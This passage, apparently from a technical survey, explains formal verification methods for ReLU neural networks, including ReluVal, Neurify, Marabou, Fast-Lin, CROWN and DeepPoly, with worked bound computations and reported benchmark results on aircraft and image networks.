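Cutting up the input region can also make very cheap bounds sufficient. In the two-neuron network from the first section, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and y = −a − b, with both inputs between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic on the whole square gives y ≥ −8. Halving the range of x₁ improves this to −6, which is still too weak to prove y > −5. Halving the range of x₂ as well produces four boxes:

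| Box | x₁ + x₂ | a | b | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs in [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | 0 | −4 |
| both inputs in [−2, 0] | [−4, 0] | 0 | [0, 4] | −4 |
| x₁ in [0, 2], x₂ in [−2, 0] | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | −4 |
| x₁ in [−2, 0], x₂ in [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | −4 |

Plain interval arithmetic now proves y ≥ −4, which is the exact minimum. Both ReLUs are stable in the first two boxes but remain unstable in the other two, where their ranges are short enough that the impossible combination a = b = 2 does not push the bound below −4.

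In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) built the solver ReluVal on this idea. It uses neither an SMT solver nor linear programs. They prove that the error of interval arithmetic shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes, so enough cuts will prove any property that holds with some margin.

ReluVal reduces the number of cuts needed by replacing ordinary intervals with *symbolic intervals*. For each neuron, it stores two linear expressions in the network's inputs, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound, instead of two numbers. In Wang and colleagues' example, x lies between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Ordinary intervals put the output between 0 and 22. Cutting the range of y in half and combining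 the two results narrows this to between 2 and 20. With symbolic intervals, ReluVal subtracts the expressions themselves to get x + 2y, which gives the exact range of 6 to 16 without any cuts.

This works because both ReLUs in the example are always active. When a ReLU is unstable, ReluVal generally discards the expressions and uses zero as the lower bound and the ReLU's largest possible input as the upper bound. On the full square of the two-neuron network, this again gives y ≥ −8, no better than interval arithmetic. Cutting the input region therefore also helps because ReluVal keeps the expressions for every ReLU that becomes stable.

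To choose which input to split, ReluVal bounds the gradient of the output with respect to each input and multiplies that bound by the width of the input's range. If the gradient keeps the same sign throughout a range, the extreme outputs occur at its ends, so ReluVal checks only the two end values. It looks for counterexamples by running the network at the midpoint of each box. It also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so floating-point errors cannot make a bound unsafe.

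Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of cuts by 49% and the running time by 99.99% compared with ordinary intervals. Reducing the depth can shorten the running time this much because the number of boxes can double with each level. Choosing cuts by gradient took 96% less time than cutting the inputs in a fixed order, and the check for constant signs saved 17%.

Since ReluVal can keep splitting the input range after it finds a counterexample, it can map where a network fails. In one test it held every input constant except the distance to the intruder and divided the range from 400 to 10,000 feet into 262,144 pieces. It found wrong advisories only beyond about 6,402 feet.

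### Keeping a slope for unstable ReLUs

The weak point of ReluVal is that it throws away an unstable neuron's dependence on the inputs. In Neurify, its successor, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, kept part of this dependence. For a ReLU whose input z has bounds l < 0 < u, Neurify uses

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line is the top of Planet's triangle. The lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin. The region between them is larger than the triangle and includes negative outputs, but each line is a single linear expression that Neurify can pass to the next layer. Fast-Lin, which another group developed at about the same time, uses a similar relaxation.

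In the two-neuron network, both slopes are ½, so

a ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 2
b ≤ −½(x₁ + x₂) + 2.

Adding these cancels the inputs and gives a + b ≤ 4 and y ≥ −4. Planet's triangles give the same bound, but Neurify obtains it by substitution, without a linear program or cuts.

If the bounds do not settle a query, Neurify splits unstable ReLUs one at a time, starting with those whose inputs have the largest estimated effect on the output. For each split, it solves one linear program for the active case and one for the inactive case. These programs are small because every bound is written in terms of the network's inputs, so the hidden neurons need no variables. When a program has a solution, Neurify runs the network on that solution to check whether it is a real counterexample. If it is not, Neurify splits another ReLU.

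### Times on the aircraft networks

Wang and colleagues compared both tools with Reluplex on the ten original properties and five new ones. These are the total times for the original ten, as reported with Neurify:

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 5.1 days | 4.1 h | 7.6 min |
| 2 | 34.3 h | 32.6 h | 4.6 h |
| 3 | 9.7 h | 5.3 h | 10 min |
| 4 | 3.9 h | 7.4 min | 55 s |
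| 5 | 6.4 h | 3.6 min | 21 s |
| 6 | 61.2 h | 47 s | 1.5 s |
| 7 | over 24 h | 2.6 h | 9.4 min |
| 8 | 12.0 h | 40 s | 33 s |
| 9 | 32.3 h | 4.3 h | 15.4 min |
| 10 | 6.6 h | 11 s | 1.2 s |

ReluVal and Neurify finished properties 1 and 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. Speedups on the other properties varied widely. ReluVal was barely faster than Reluplex on property 2 but 4,729 times as fast on property 6, where Neurify was about 149,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

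The speedups vary so widely that any average is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues put ReluVal's speedup at 200 times "on average". For Neurify they give 5,000 times, which they call an average in one place and a maximum in another, although their table contains much larger speedups. The speedups in total time over the ten properties are smaller. Reluplex took over 13 days, ReluVal about 49 hours and Neurify 5.3 hours, so ReluVal was at least 6 times as fast as Reluplex, and Neurify at least 59 times.

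Property 2 accounts for two thirds of ReluVal's total running time. The property is false for almost all of the 34 networks in this comparison, so the task was mostly to find counterexamples. Trying the midpoint of each box may be a slow way to find them. Wang and colleagues had left out two other networks because rounding errors made Reluplex report false counterexamples for them.

Both new tools also ran on several processor cores at once. They divide the input region into boxes that cores can check without communicating, whereas Reluplex's search is much harder to divide. This helps users with large computers, but it means that the speedups do not measure the efficiency of the algorithms alone. Bunel and colleagues' single-core test is better evidence that Reluplex had fallen behind for other reasons.

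### The limits of cutting inputs

The same methods did less well on image networks, which have far more inputs. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by up to 1, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 2, it proved 721, and the share of images proved robust fell quickly towards zero as the limit rose to 5.

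Neurify went further because it splits ReLUs. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 5, its bounds alone left 58 of 100 images undecided after the time limit, and splitting reduced this to 12. When each pixel could change by up to 10, 90 images remained undecided even with splitting. Wang and colleagues also applied Neurify to a steering network for cars with over 10,000 ReLUs. For five of ten images, it proved that changing each pixel by up to 1 would shift the steering angle by less than 30 degrees. For changes of up to 2, it proved this for only one image.

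Bunel and colleagues found that their own method for the aircraft networks also worked poorly on images. They took a convolutional MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs and selected queries that Gurobi could solve within 100 seconds using a mixed-integer encoding. Within the same time limit, reluBaB, Planet, Reluplex and Neurify solved none of them, and BaBSB solved only some. Recomputing every bound with linear programs had become too slow.

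*BaBSR* splits ReLUs but computes bounds for the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's quick method, solving a linear program only for the final output. It estimates how much each split would raise the quick bound, and can score every ReLU in a single backward pass. On the full-sized version of the network, with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR clearly outperformed Gurobi. On the smaller version, it was faster on easy queries, but Gurobi was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. The best balance between the speed and tightness of bounds thus depended on the network, with faster bounds working better on larger networks.

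### Marabou

Reluplex's developers responded in 2019 with a new solver, Marabou. It keeps Reluplex's central idea of repairing ReLU constraints and splitting only when repairs keep failing, but adds techniques from the solvers that had overtaken Reluplex.

Marabou uses ReluVal's symbolic intervals to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons during the search. Reluplex had derived its bounds from individual equations and ReLU constraints, without using the layout of the network. Marabou also replaces GLPK with its own simplex program, because exchanging queries and results with GLPK had slowed Reluplex down. It accepts convolutional networks and piecewise linear functions other than ReLU, including max-pooling.

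The other major addition is a mode that divides the input region. Marabou first tries to solve the whole query within a short time limit (five seconds in the developers' tests). If it fails, it cuts the region into four parts and gives each part a limit 1.5 times as long. It repeats this for any part it still cannot solve. Separate processor cores can work on different parts, but the method can save time even on a single core, because smaller regions have tighter bounds.

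Marabou's developers tested it on 180 ACAS Xu queries with four cores and a limit of one hour per query. It was generally faster than Planet but slower than ReluVal, though it beat ReluVal on some queries. They concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning about the network as a whole, which they considered a key part of ReluVal's success. Marabou gained more than ReluVal from additional cores. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average, and both tools solved all the queries within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

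Marabou continued in this direction. It entered the ACAS Xu category again in 2024. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that by then it combined a specialized convex optimization method with abstract interpretation, which passes whole sets of possible values through a network. In *Marabou 2.0* (2024), its developers rate its performance on par with the leading tools.

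## How did dual linear programs lead to Fast-Lin and CROWN?

The quick bound in Bunel and colleagues' solvers came from machine-learning researchers who wanted to avoid case splits altogether. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) wanted to train networks to be provably robust, which meant repeatedly bounding the worst case for every training image. Exact solvers were far too slow for this. Linear programs based on Planet's triangle relaxation were also too slow, because each program has a variable for every neuron and each image of a digit needs nine programs, one for each wrong label. Wong and Kolter kept the triangle relaxation but found a way to bound the linear program's minimum without solving it.

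### Bounding a linear program without solving it

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program whose variables are multipliers for the constraints of the first. Multiplying each constraint by a multiplier of the right sign and adding them up gives another inequality that every solution must satisfy. With suitable multipliers, the hidden variables cancel, and the inequality becomes a lower bound on the quantity to minimize. Such multipliers form a *feasible* solution of the dual, and *weak duality* is the rule that every feasible dual solution gives a valid bound. Solving the dual finds the tightest of these bounds, but a verifier can use any of them and remain sound.

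The two-neuron network from the first section makes a small example. It computes a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s), where s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4. Suppose its output is y = a − b instead of −a − b. This output always equals s, so its minimum is −4. The triangles require, among other things, that

a ≥ 0
a ≥ s
b ≤ 2 − s/2.

Pick any number α between 0 and 1. Multiplying the first constraint by 1 − α and the second by α, then adding them, gives a ≥ αs. Combining this with the limit on b gives

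a − b ≥ (α + ½)s − 2.

Since s is never below −4, we have y ≥ −4 − 4α. This holds for every α, but some choices give a much weaker bound. The bound is −4 for α = 0, which is exact, and −8 for α = 1.

α does not affect the lower bound on the original output, y = −a − b, because that bound depends only on the upper limits on a and b.

### One backward pass

Wong and Kolter showed that a network very similar to backpropagation can produce feasible dual solutions. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts at the output and passes numbers back through the weights, multiplying them by 1 at each active ReLU and by 0 at each inactive one. The dual network does the same at stable neurons. At an unstable neuron with input bounds l and u, it multiplies a positive number by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side, and a negative number by α. Each unstable neuron can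 have its own α between 0 and 1.

For y = a − b, the pass starts with −1 at the output. The output weights are 1 and −1, so −1 arrives at a and 1 arrives at b. The ReLUs turn these numbers into −α and ½, and the first layer's weights combine them into −(α + ½) at each of the two inputs. The bound subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute values at the inputs. It also adds l times the number at every unstable neuron where that number is positive. The region here is a ball of radius ε = 2 around zero, and l is −4, so the bound is

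−2 · 2(α + ½) − 4 · ½ = −4 − 4α,

as before. In general there are also terms for the biases and for the image at the centre of the ball, but both are zero in this example.

Wong and Kolter set each α to u/(u − l) instead of using an optimizer to search for the best α at every neuron. Positive and negative numbers then get the same factor, so the backward pass is a series of matrix multiplications, which a computer can carry out for many outputs at once. In the example, α is ½ and the bound is −6, whereas α = 0 would have given the exact minimum. In an appendix, they justify their choice as the largest α that adds no penalty to the bound, but according to their theorem, no α between 0 and 1 adds a penalty.

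The pass also needs l and u for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute these with the same method, treating each hidden layer in turn as the output layer. This step takes the most computation, because it requires one pass through the network for every input and a partial pass for every unstable neuron. They considered this completely infeasible for ImageNet photographs.

The extra work gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. In a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, one output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85 over a small input region. The triangle relaxation gave bounds close to this range, while interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47.

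On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network to minimize their bound at ε = 0.1. They proved that no attack of this size could raise the network's error above 5.82%, compared with 1.80% on the unaltered test images. MIPVerify later computed the exact worst-case error as 4.38%, so the bound was only 1.44 percentage points too high.

The bound did much worse on an ordinarily trained network, where it certified no test images. The PGD attack could make that network misclassify 81.68% of the images, so no method could have certified more than about 18%.

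### Other dual methods

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) applied duality to the exact verification problem instead of a linear program. Its technique, Lagrangian relaxation, lets the values in the network violate the layers' equations, but adds each violation, times a multiplier, to the objective. This splits the problem into a tiny optimization for each neuron. For an unstable ReLU, the solver only has to compare the results at l, 0 and u. Any set of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the solver can keep adjusting them and stop at any time. The method also works for smooth activation functions. On ReLU networks, however, its best bound is the same as that of Planet's linear program, so starting from the exact problem makes the bound no tighter. Salman and colleagues later proved a similar result for many other activation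 functions.

Semidefinite programming can give tighter bounds but takes more computation. The semidefinite verifier in the MIPVerify comparison, introduced in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), allowed only one hidden layer. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then introduced a version for any ReLU network. It was tighter than earlier relaxations and gave useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained to suit it. Later, *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) reported better results than the earlier Lagrangian method, and *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) presented a semidefinite method that needs less memory.

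### Fast-Lin: two parallel lines

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, derived nearly the same algorithm as Wong and Kolter without using duality. They wanted a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, a radius within which no adversarial example exists. Their method, Fast-Lin, replaces each ReLU with linear functions and substitutes these backwards through the network until the input is the only variable left.

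Write the layers of the network as

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + βₖ and hₖ = ReLU(zₖ),

where h₀ is the input x, βₖ is a vector of biases, and the last layer, m, has no ReLU. For an unstable neuron with input z, Fast-Lin uses the same two lines as Neurify:

d·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ d·z − d·l, where d = u/(u − l).

An active neuron has d = 1 and an inactive one has d = 0, and neither needs the offset −d·l.

To bound one output from below, Fast-Lin starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the values in hₘ₋₁ plus a bias. It replaces each value with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The lines are parallel, so a neuron with weight w contributes w·d·z in both cases. A negative w also adds the constant −w·d·l, which lowers the bound.

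Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix that contains the slopes d of layer k. The coefficients of zₘ₋₁ are then

Aₘ₋₁ = WₘDₘ₋₁.

The next step replaces zₘ₋₁ with Wₘ₋₁hₘ₋₂ + βₘ₋₁. This gives a weighted sum of ReLU outputs plus a constant, exactly as at the start, but one layer closer to the input. Repeating the step gives the recursion

Aₖ₋₁ = AₖWₖDₖ₋₁,

which ends at the input, where D₀ is the identity matrix. The result is a linear lower bound on the output,

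f(x) ≥ A₀x + C.

The constant C contains the last layer's bias, the terms Aₖβₖ from the other layers, and −A·l for every unstable neuron whose coefficient A is negative.

Minimizing a linear function over a ball does not require an optimizer. If x can be at most ε away from x₀, then

f(x) ≥ A₀x₀ + C − ε‖A₀‖*,

where ‖A₀‖* is the *dual norm* of A₀, the largest amount by which a change of size 1 can alter A₀x. For an ℓ∞ ball, this is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst change moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the output. If distance means the total change over all pixels (the ℓ1 norm), the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient, because the worst change spends everything on one pixel. For ordinary Euclidean distance (ℓ2), it is the Euclidean length of A₀.

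The upper bound uses the same coefficients and differs only in its constants, so Fast-Lin gets both bounds from one set of matrix products. Like Wong and Kolter, it finds l and u by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output.

In the two-neuron network, both slopes are ½. For y = a − b, A₁ is (½, −½) and A₀ is (1, 1). Only b has a negative coefficient, so C = −(−½)(−4) = −2, and the bound is −2 − 2(1 + 1) = −6. For y = −a − b, both entries of A₁ are −½, and their contributions to A₀ cancel, so A₀ is zero. Each neuron adds −2 to C, so the bound is −4, which is the exact minimum.

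To certify an image, Fast-Lin applies this procedure to the difference between the correct label's score and a wrong label's score. It uses binary search to find the largest ε at which the lower bound on this difference is positive. Bounding the difference directly gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately, because effects of the input that the two scores share cancel out.

### Why the two methods meet

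Fast-Lin's coefficients are the numbers in Wong and Kolter's backward pass with the signs reversed. In the dual, α sets how a neuron's weight is divided between the triangle's two lower sides, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Mixing these constraints gives ReLU(z) ≥ αz, so α is the slope of a lower line through the origin. Wong and Kolter's choice, α = u/(u − l), makes this line parallel to the triangle's upper side, and Fast-Lin uses the same pair of lines.

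Weng and colleagues noticed the match and called it a coincidence, because they had chosen parallel lines to save computation. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* classifies the dual method under the triangle relaxation and Fast-Lin under the parallel one. This classification reflects how each derivation begins, but both methods compute the same bounds when the dual method uses Wong and Kolter's fixed α. To search for the largest certifiable ε, Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, while Fast-Lin uses binary search.

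For given values of l and u, the best choice of α at every neuron gives the same bound as solving the triangle program. A linear programming solver in effect searches for the best lower lines, whereas Fast-Lin fixes them in advance.

### How much tightness did Fast-Lin give up?

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on 100 random images per network, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0309, and the linear program certified 0.0319. The exact average, computed with Reluplex, was 0.0777, about two and a half times as large.

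Solving the linear program thus closed only about 2% of the gap between Fast-Lin and the exact value. Almost all the lost tightness came from the triangle relaxation, which both methods share. Results were similar for a three-layer network of the same width: 0.0229 with Fast-Lin, 0.0246 with linear programs for every neuron, and 0.0682 with Reluplex.

Reluplex was not feasible on larger networks. The attack column in the table gives the average distortion of the adversarial examples that an attack found, so the true minimum distortion lies between the certified radius and that figure. All times are per image on one processor core.

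| Network | Fast-Lin radius | Linear program radius | Attack | Fast-Lin time | Linear program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.129 | 0.156 s | 20.8 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 0.148 | 1.12 s | 52.7 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | infeasible | 0.130 | 2.25 s | – |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | infeasible | 0.024 | 26.2 s | – |
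| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | infeasible | 0.022 | 10.6 s | – |

On the first network, Fast-Lin was 133 times as fast as the linear program and its radius was 8.9% smaller, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes. Weng and colleagues also report that Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times as fast as Reluplex on the small networks, although only Reluplex computes an exact answer.

The bounds weakened quickly with depth. The attack distance was about 4 times the certified radius for two layers, 7 times for three and 16 times for four. A better attack might have found closer adversarial examples, but the certified radius on MNIST fell by almost three quarters from two layers to four while the attack distance barely changed. This suggests the gap widened mostly because the bounds became looser. Each radius also covers only one wrong label per image, so the radius that is safe against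 every wrong label would be smaller.

Fast-Lin nevertheless detected real differences between networks that had not been trained to suit the verifier. On a three-layer MNIST network, adversarial training raised the average certified radius from 0.022 to 0.173. Defensive distillation, a training method that other researchers had already shown to be vulnerable to stronger attacks, raised it only to 0.038.

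The paper also introduces Fast-Lip, which bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change near the image. If this difference is g at the image and changes by at most L per unit of distance, no change to the image smaller than g/L can make it negative. Fast-Lip was usually weaker than Fast-Lin, especially on deep networks. But on the two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, its average ℓ1 radius was 14% larger than the linear program's.

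None of these methods is guaranteed to come close to the true minimum distortion on every network. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the minimum ℓ1 distortion to within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Their proof builds a network that encodes the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a larger set. Each input represents a set, and each element has its own neuron. The output changes only when the chosen inputs represent sets that cover every element, so finding a small distortion means finding a small cover.

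### CROWN: a lower line for each neuron

Parallel lines are convenient but often not the closest fit to the ReLU. A few months later, largely the same group dropped the requirement that the lines be parallel in CROWN, presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). CROWN keeps the upper line but can use αz as the lower line, with any α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. DeepPoly, which came out of abstract interpretation, also allows lines with different slopes.

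Zhang and colleagues choose α to minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The two enclose a triangle of area αl²/2 to the left of zero and one of area (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN therefore uses α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 9, the total area is 0.5 with α = 1, compared with 4.5 for Fast-Lin's slope of 0.9.

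The substitution works as before, except that a neuron's slope now depends on the sign of its coefficient. For a lower bound on the output, CROWN uses the lower line if the coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. For an upper bound, it does the reverse. The two bounds no longer share their coefficients, so CROWN computes two sets of matrices. For m layers of n neurons each, the total work grows as m²n³, which is polynomial but still substantial for wide networks.

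Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on the same networks, images and wrong labels as the Fast-Lin tests. The average certified ℓ∞ radius rose by 21% on the four-layer MNIST network, from 0.0082 to 0.0100, and by 26% on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, from 0.0013 to 0.0017. Across the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the gains on these two networks ranged from 19% to 26%. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin. On both networks, the adversarial examples from the earlier attacks were still at about 13 times the certified ℓ∞ radius, so better lines closed only a small part of the gap.

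### When the rule picks the wrong slope

Minimizing the area does not always give the best bound. In the two-neuron network, l is −4 and u is 4, so every lower line leaves the same area, 8. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 when there is a tie, which gives a lower bound of −8 on y = a − b. This is worse than Fast-Lin's bound of −6.

A different output reverses the order. Add a third neuron, c = ReLU(s + 4), which is always active and so equals s + 4. For y = a − c, the lower line for a gives

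a − c ≥ (α − 1)s − 4.

The right side is smallest at s = 4, where it equals 4α − 8. The best choice is now α = 1.

| Lower slope for a | Bound on −a − b | Bound on a − b | Bound on a − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| ½ (Fast-Lin) | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 (CROWN) | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| True minimum | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The neuron a has the same input bounds in every column, but the best slope depends on where the output is lowest, which depends on the rest of the network. When b is subtracted, the minimum is at s = −4, where a is zero and the flat line is exact. When c is subtracted, the bound is weakest where s is large, and there the line with slope 1 is exact. A rule based only on l and u cannot distinguish these cases. CROWN's gains show that its rule worked well on average on the networks tested, but a search over the slopes could do better for a particular output, though it would take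 more computation.

### Other activation functions

CROWN needs only one line above the activation function and one below it, so it is not limited to ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues worked out the lines for tanh, the sigmoid and arctan, which are all S-shaped. To the right of zero, these curves bend downwards, so the straight line between the curve's points at the two ends of the neuron's input range stays below the curve, and any tangent stays above it. To the left of zero, the curves bend upwards and the reverse is true.

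If the input range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve to the right of zero. CROWN finds the point of contact by binary search, and constructs the lower line in the same way from the right end point. If the point of contact would fall outside the range, the line between the two end points works instead.

On three-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.026 for ReLU, 0.021 for sigmoid, 0.014 for arctan and 0.012 for tanh. Certifying each image took about 1.4 seconds with ReLU and 1.8 seconds with the smooth functions. The networks have similar accuracy but different weights, so the smaller radii could mean that the networks with smooth functions are less robust, or only that their bounds are looser. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing some of the lines with quadratic curves, which gave good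 bounds on small two-layer networks but required an iterative optimizer.

The experiments with Fast-Lin and CROWN used only fully connected networks. A later tool, CNN-Cert, extended the same linear bounds to more general architectures, including convolutional networks, according to *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021).

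## How did abstract interpretation lead to DeepPoly?

While machine-learning researchers were developing Fast-Lin and CROWN, a group at ETH Zurich derived very similar bounds using ideas from program analysis. They started from *abstract interpretation*, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about all possible runs of a program without running it.

### Enclosing a set in a simpler shape

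Abstract interpretation replaces a possibly infinite set of values with a simpler shape that contains it. The shapes an analysis may use form its *abstract domain*. Each operation in the program has a rule, called an *abstract transformer*, which takes a shape containing every possible input to the operation and produces one containing every possible output. Applying these rules in order gives a shape that contains every possible result of the program. If all points in this final shape satisfy the property, the property holds. If some do not, the program may violate the property, or the shape may be too large. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

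The simplest example is interval arithmetic, whose shapes are boxes. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares boxes with two other domains on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The goal is to prove that 2x₁ − x₂ is at least −2 at all four.

| Domain | Shape around the four points | Range of 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 | [−3, 3] |
| Zonotopes | x₁ = 1 + ½η₁ + ½η₂ and x₂ = 2 + ½η₁ + ½η₃ | [−2, 2] |
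| Polyhedra | x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ x₁ | [−1, 2] |

The polyhedron gives the exact range, the zonotope just manages to prove the property, and the box fails.

A *zonotope* describes each variable as a central value plus multiples of *noise symbols*, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Variables can share noise symbols, which lets a zonotope record dependencies between them that a box cannot. Here x₁ and x₂ share η₁, so half of its effect cancels in 2x₁ − x₂. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, so the analysis of a neural network loses precision only at activation functions and max-pooling.

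Polyhedra are even more precise, but they took several days on the smallest networks Gehr and colleagues tested. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that the classical domains suit neural networks poorly because networks contain many nonlinear steps but usually no loops. Much of the Zurich group's work was designing shapes and rules for this kind of program.

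### AI2: split and merge

AI2 handles a ReLU by cutting the zonotope in two. It sets the ReLU's input to zero in the part where that input is negative, then encloses both parts in a new zonotope. Reluplex and Planet also split ReLUs into cases, but they have to follow each case through the rest of the network. AI2 merges the cases immediately, so their number does not grow.

A slice of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so both the cut and the merge can lose precision by adding false points. If the network in the example applies a ReLU to 2x₁ − x₂, AI2's new zonotope includes outputs as low as −1, although a ReLU cannot output a negative number. To reduce such errors, AI2 can keep up to a fixed number of separate zonotopes instead of merging everything into one.

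Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on images with altered lighting. Every pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ could independently take any value between its original brightness and 1, the maximum. Ten images and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per network. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 properties with boxes, 43 with single zonotopes and 45 with up to 64 zonotopes at a time. Reluplex proved none within its limit of one hour per property, though it found some counterexamples. On networks with up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved about the same properties.

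AI2 also worked on convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support. On an MNIST convolutional network, it proved 80% of the properties with zonotopes and none with boxes, at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045. The input regions in these properties are less demanding than ℓ∞ balls because only pixels that are already bright can change. In one example, 84 of the 784 pixels could change.

### DeepZ: one rule for the ReLU

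The cutting and merging made AI2 slow as well as imprecise. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented later the same year, replaces both steps with a single formula. For an unstable ReLU with input x between l and u, the output is

y = λx + μ + μη, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

and η is a new noise symbol. As η goes from −1 to 1, y moves from λx to λ(x − l). These are the two parallel lines that Fast-Lin and Neurify use. Singh and colleagues proved that this formula encloses the smallest area of any zonotope rule that changes only the expression for y. The area is −l·u, twice that of Planet's triangle.

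In the two-neuron network from the first section, the inputs are x₁ = 2η₁ and x₂ = 2η₂. Both ReLUs have l = −4 and u = 4, so λ is ½ and μ is 1. This gives

a = 1 + η₁ + η₂ + η₃
b = 1 − η₁ − η₂ + η₄
y = −a − b = −2 − η₃ − η₄.

The input terms appear in a and b with opposite signs, so they cancel, which gives y its exact range of −4 to 0. For y = a − b, the input terms add up instead, and DeepZ's lower bound is −6, the same as Fast-Lin's.

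Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ and Fast-Lin always have the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks. Fast-Lin substitutes backwards from each layer to the input, while DeepZ carries its expressions forward. In single-threaded tests, DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin. Its running time depends on the number of noise symbols, and every unstable ReLU adds one, so larger input regions take longer.

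The largest network in the DeepZ experiments was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 88,500 hidden units. DeepZ verified 97% of cases at ε = 0.1, taking an average of 133 seconds each. The network was far larger than exact solvers could usually handle, but it had been trained with DiffAI, a certified training method that also uses zonotopes and came from the same group. On a smaller network trained the same way, with 34,688 hidden units, the share verified fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3.

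### DeepPoly: two constraints and two numbers

A zonotope always bounds an unstable ReLU with two parallel lines. DeepPoly, introduced by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, does not require the lines to be parallel. For every variable in the network, it stores a linear lower constraint, a linear upper constraint, and numeric lower and upper bounds. The constraints may refer only to variables that come earlier in the network.

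For a weighted sum, both constraints equal the sum itself, so they are exact. For an unstable ReLU, the upper constraint is the upper edge of Planet's triangle, and the lower constraint is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever gives the smaller area. With l = −1 and u = 9, DeepPoly chooses y ≥ x, which gives an area of 5, compared with 9 for DeepZ and 4.5 for the triangle. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and the two are equal only when u = −l.

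Using both lower constraints would give the full triangle, but the number of constraints could grow exponentially. Each ReLU with a positive weight in a sum could be replaced by either of its two lower constraints, so a single substitution into a sum of 20 such ReLUs could produce about a million lower constraints.

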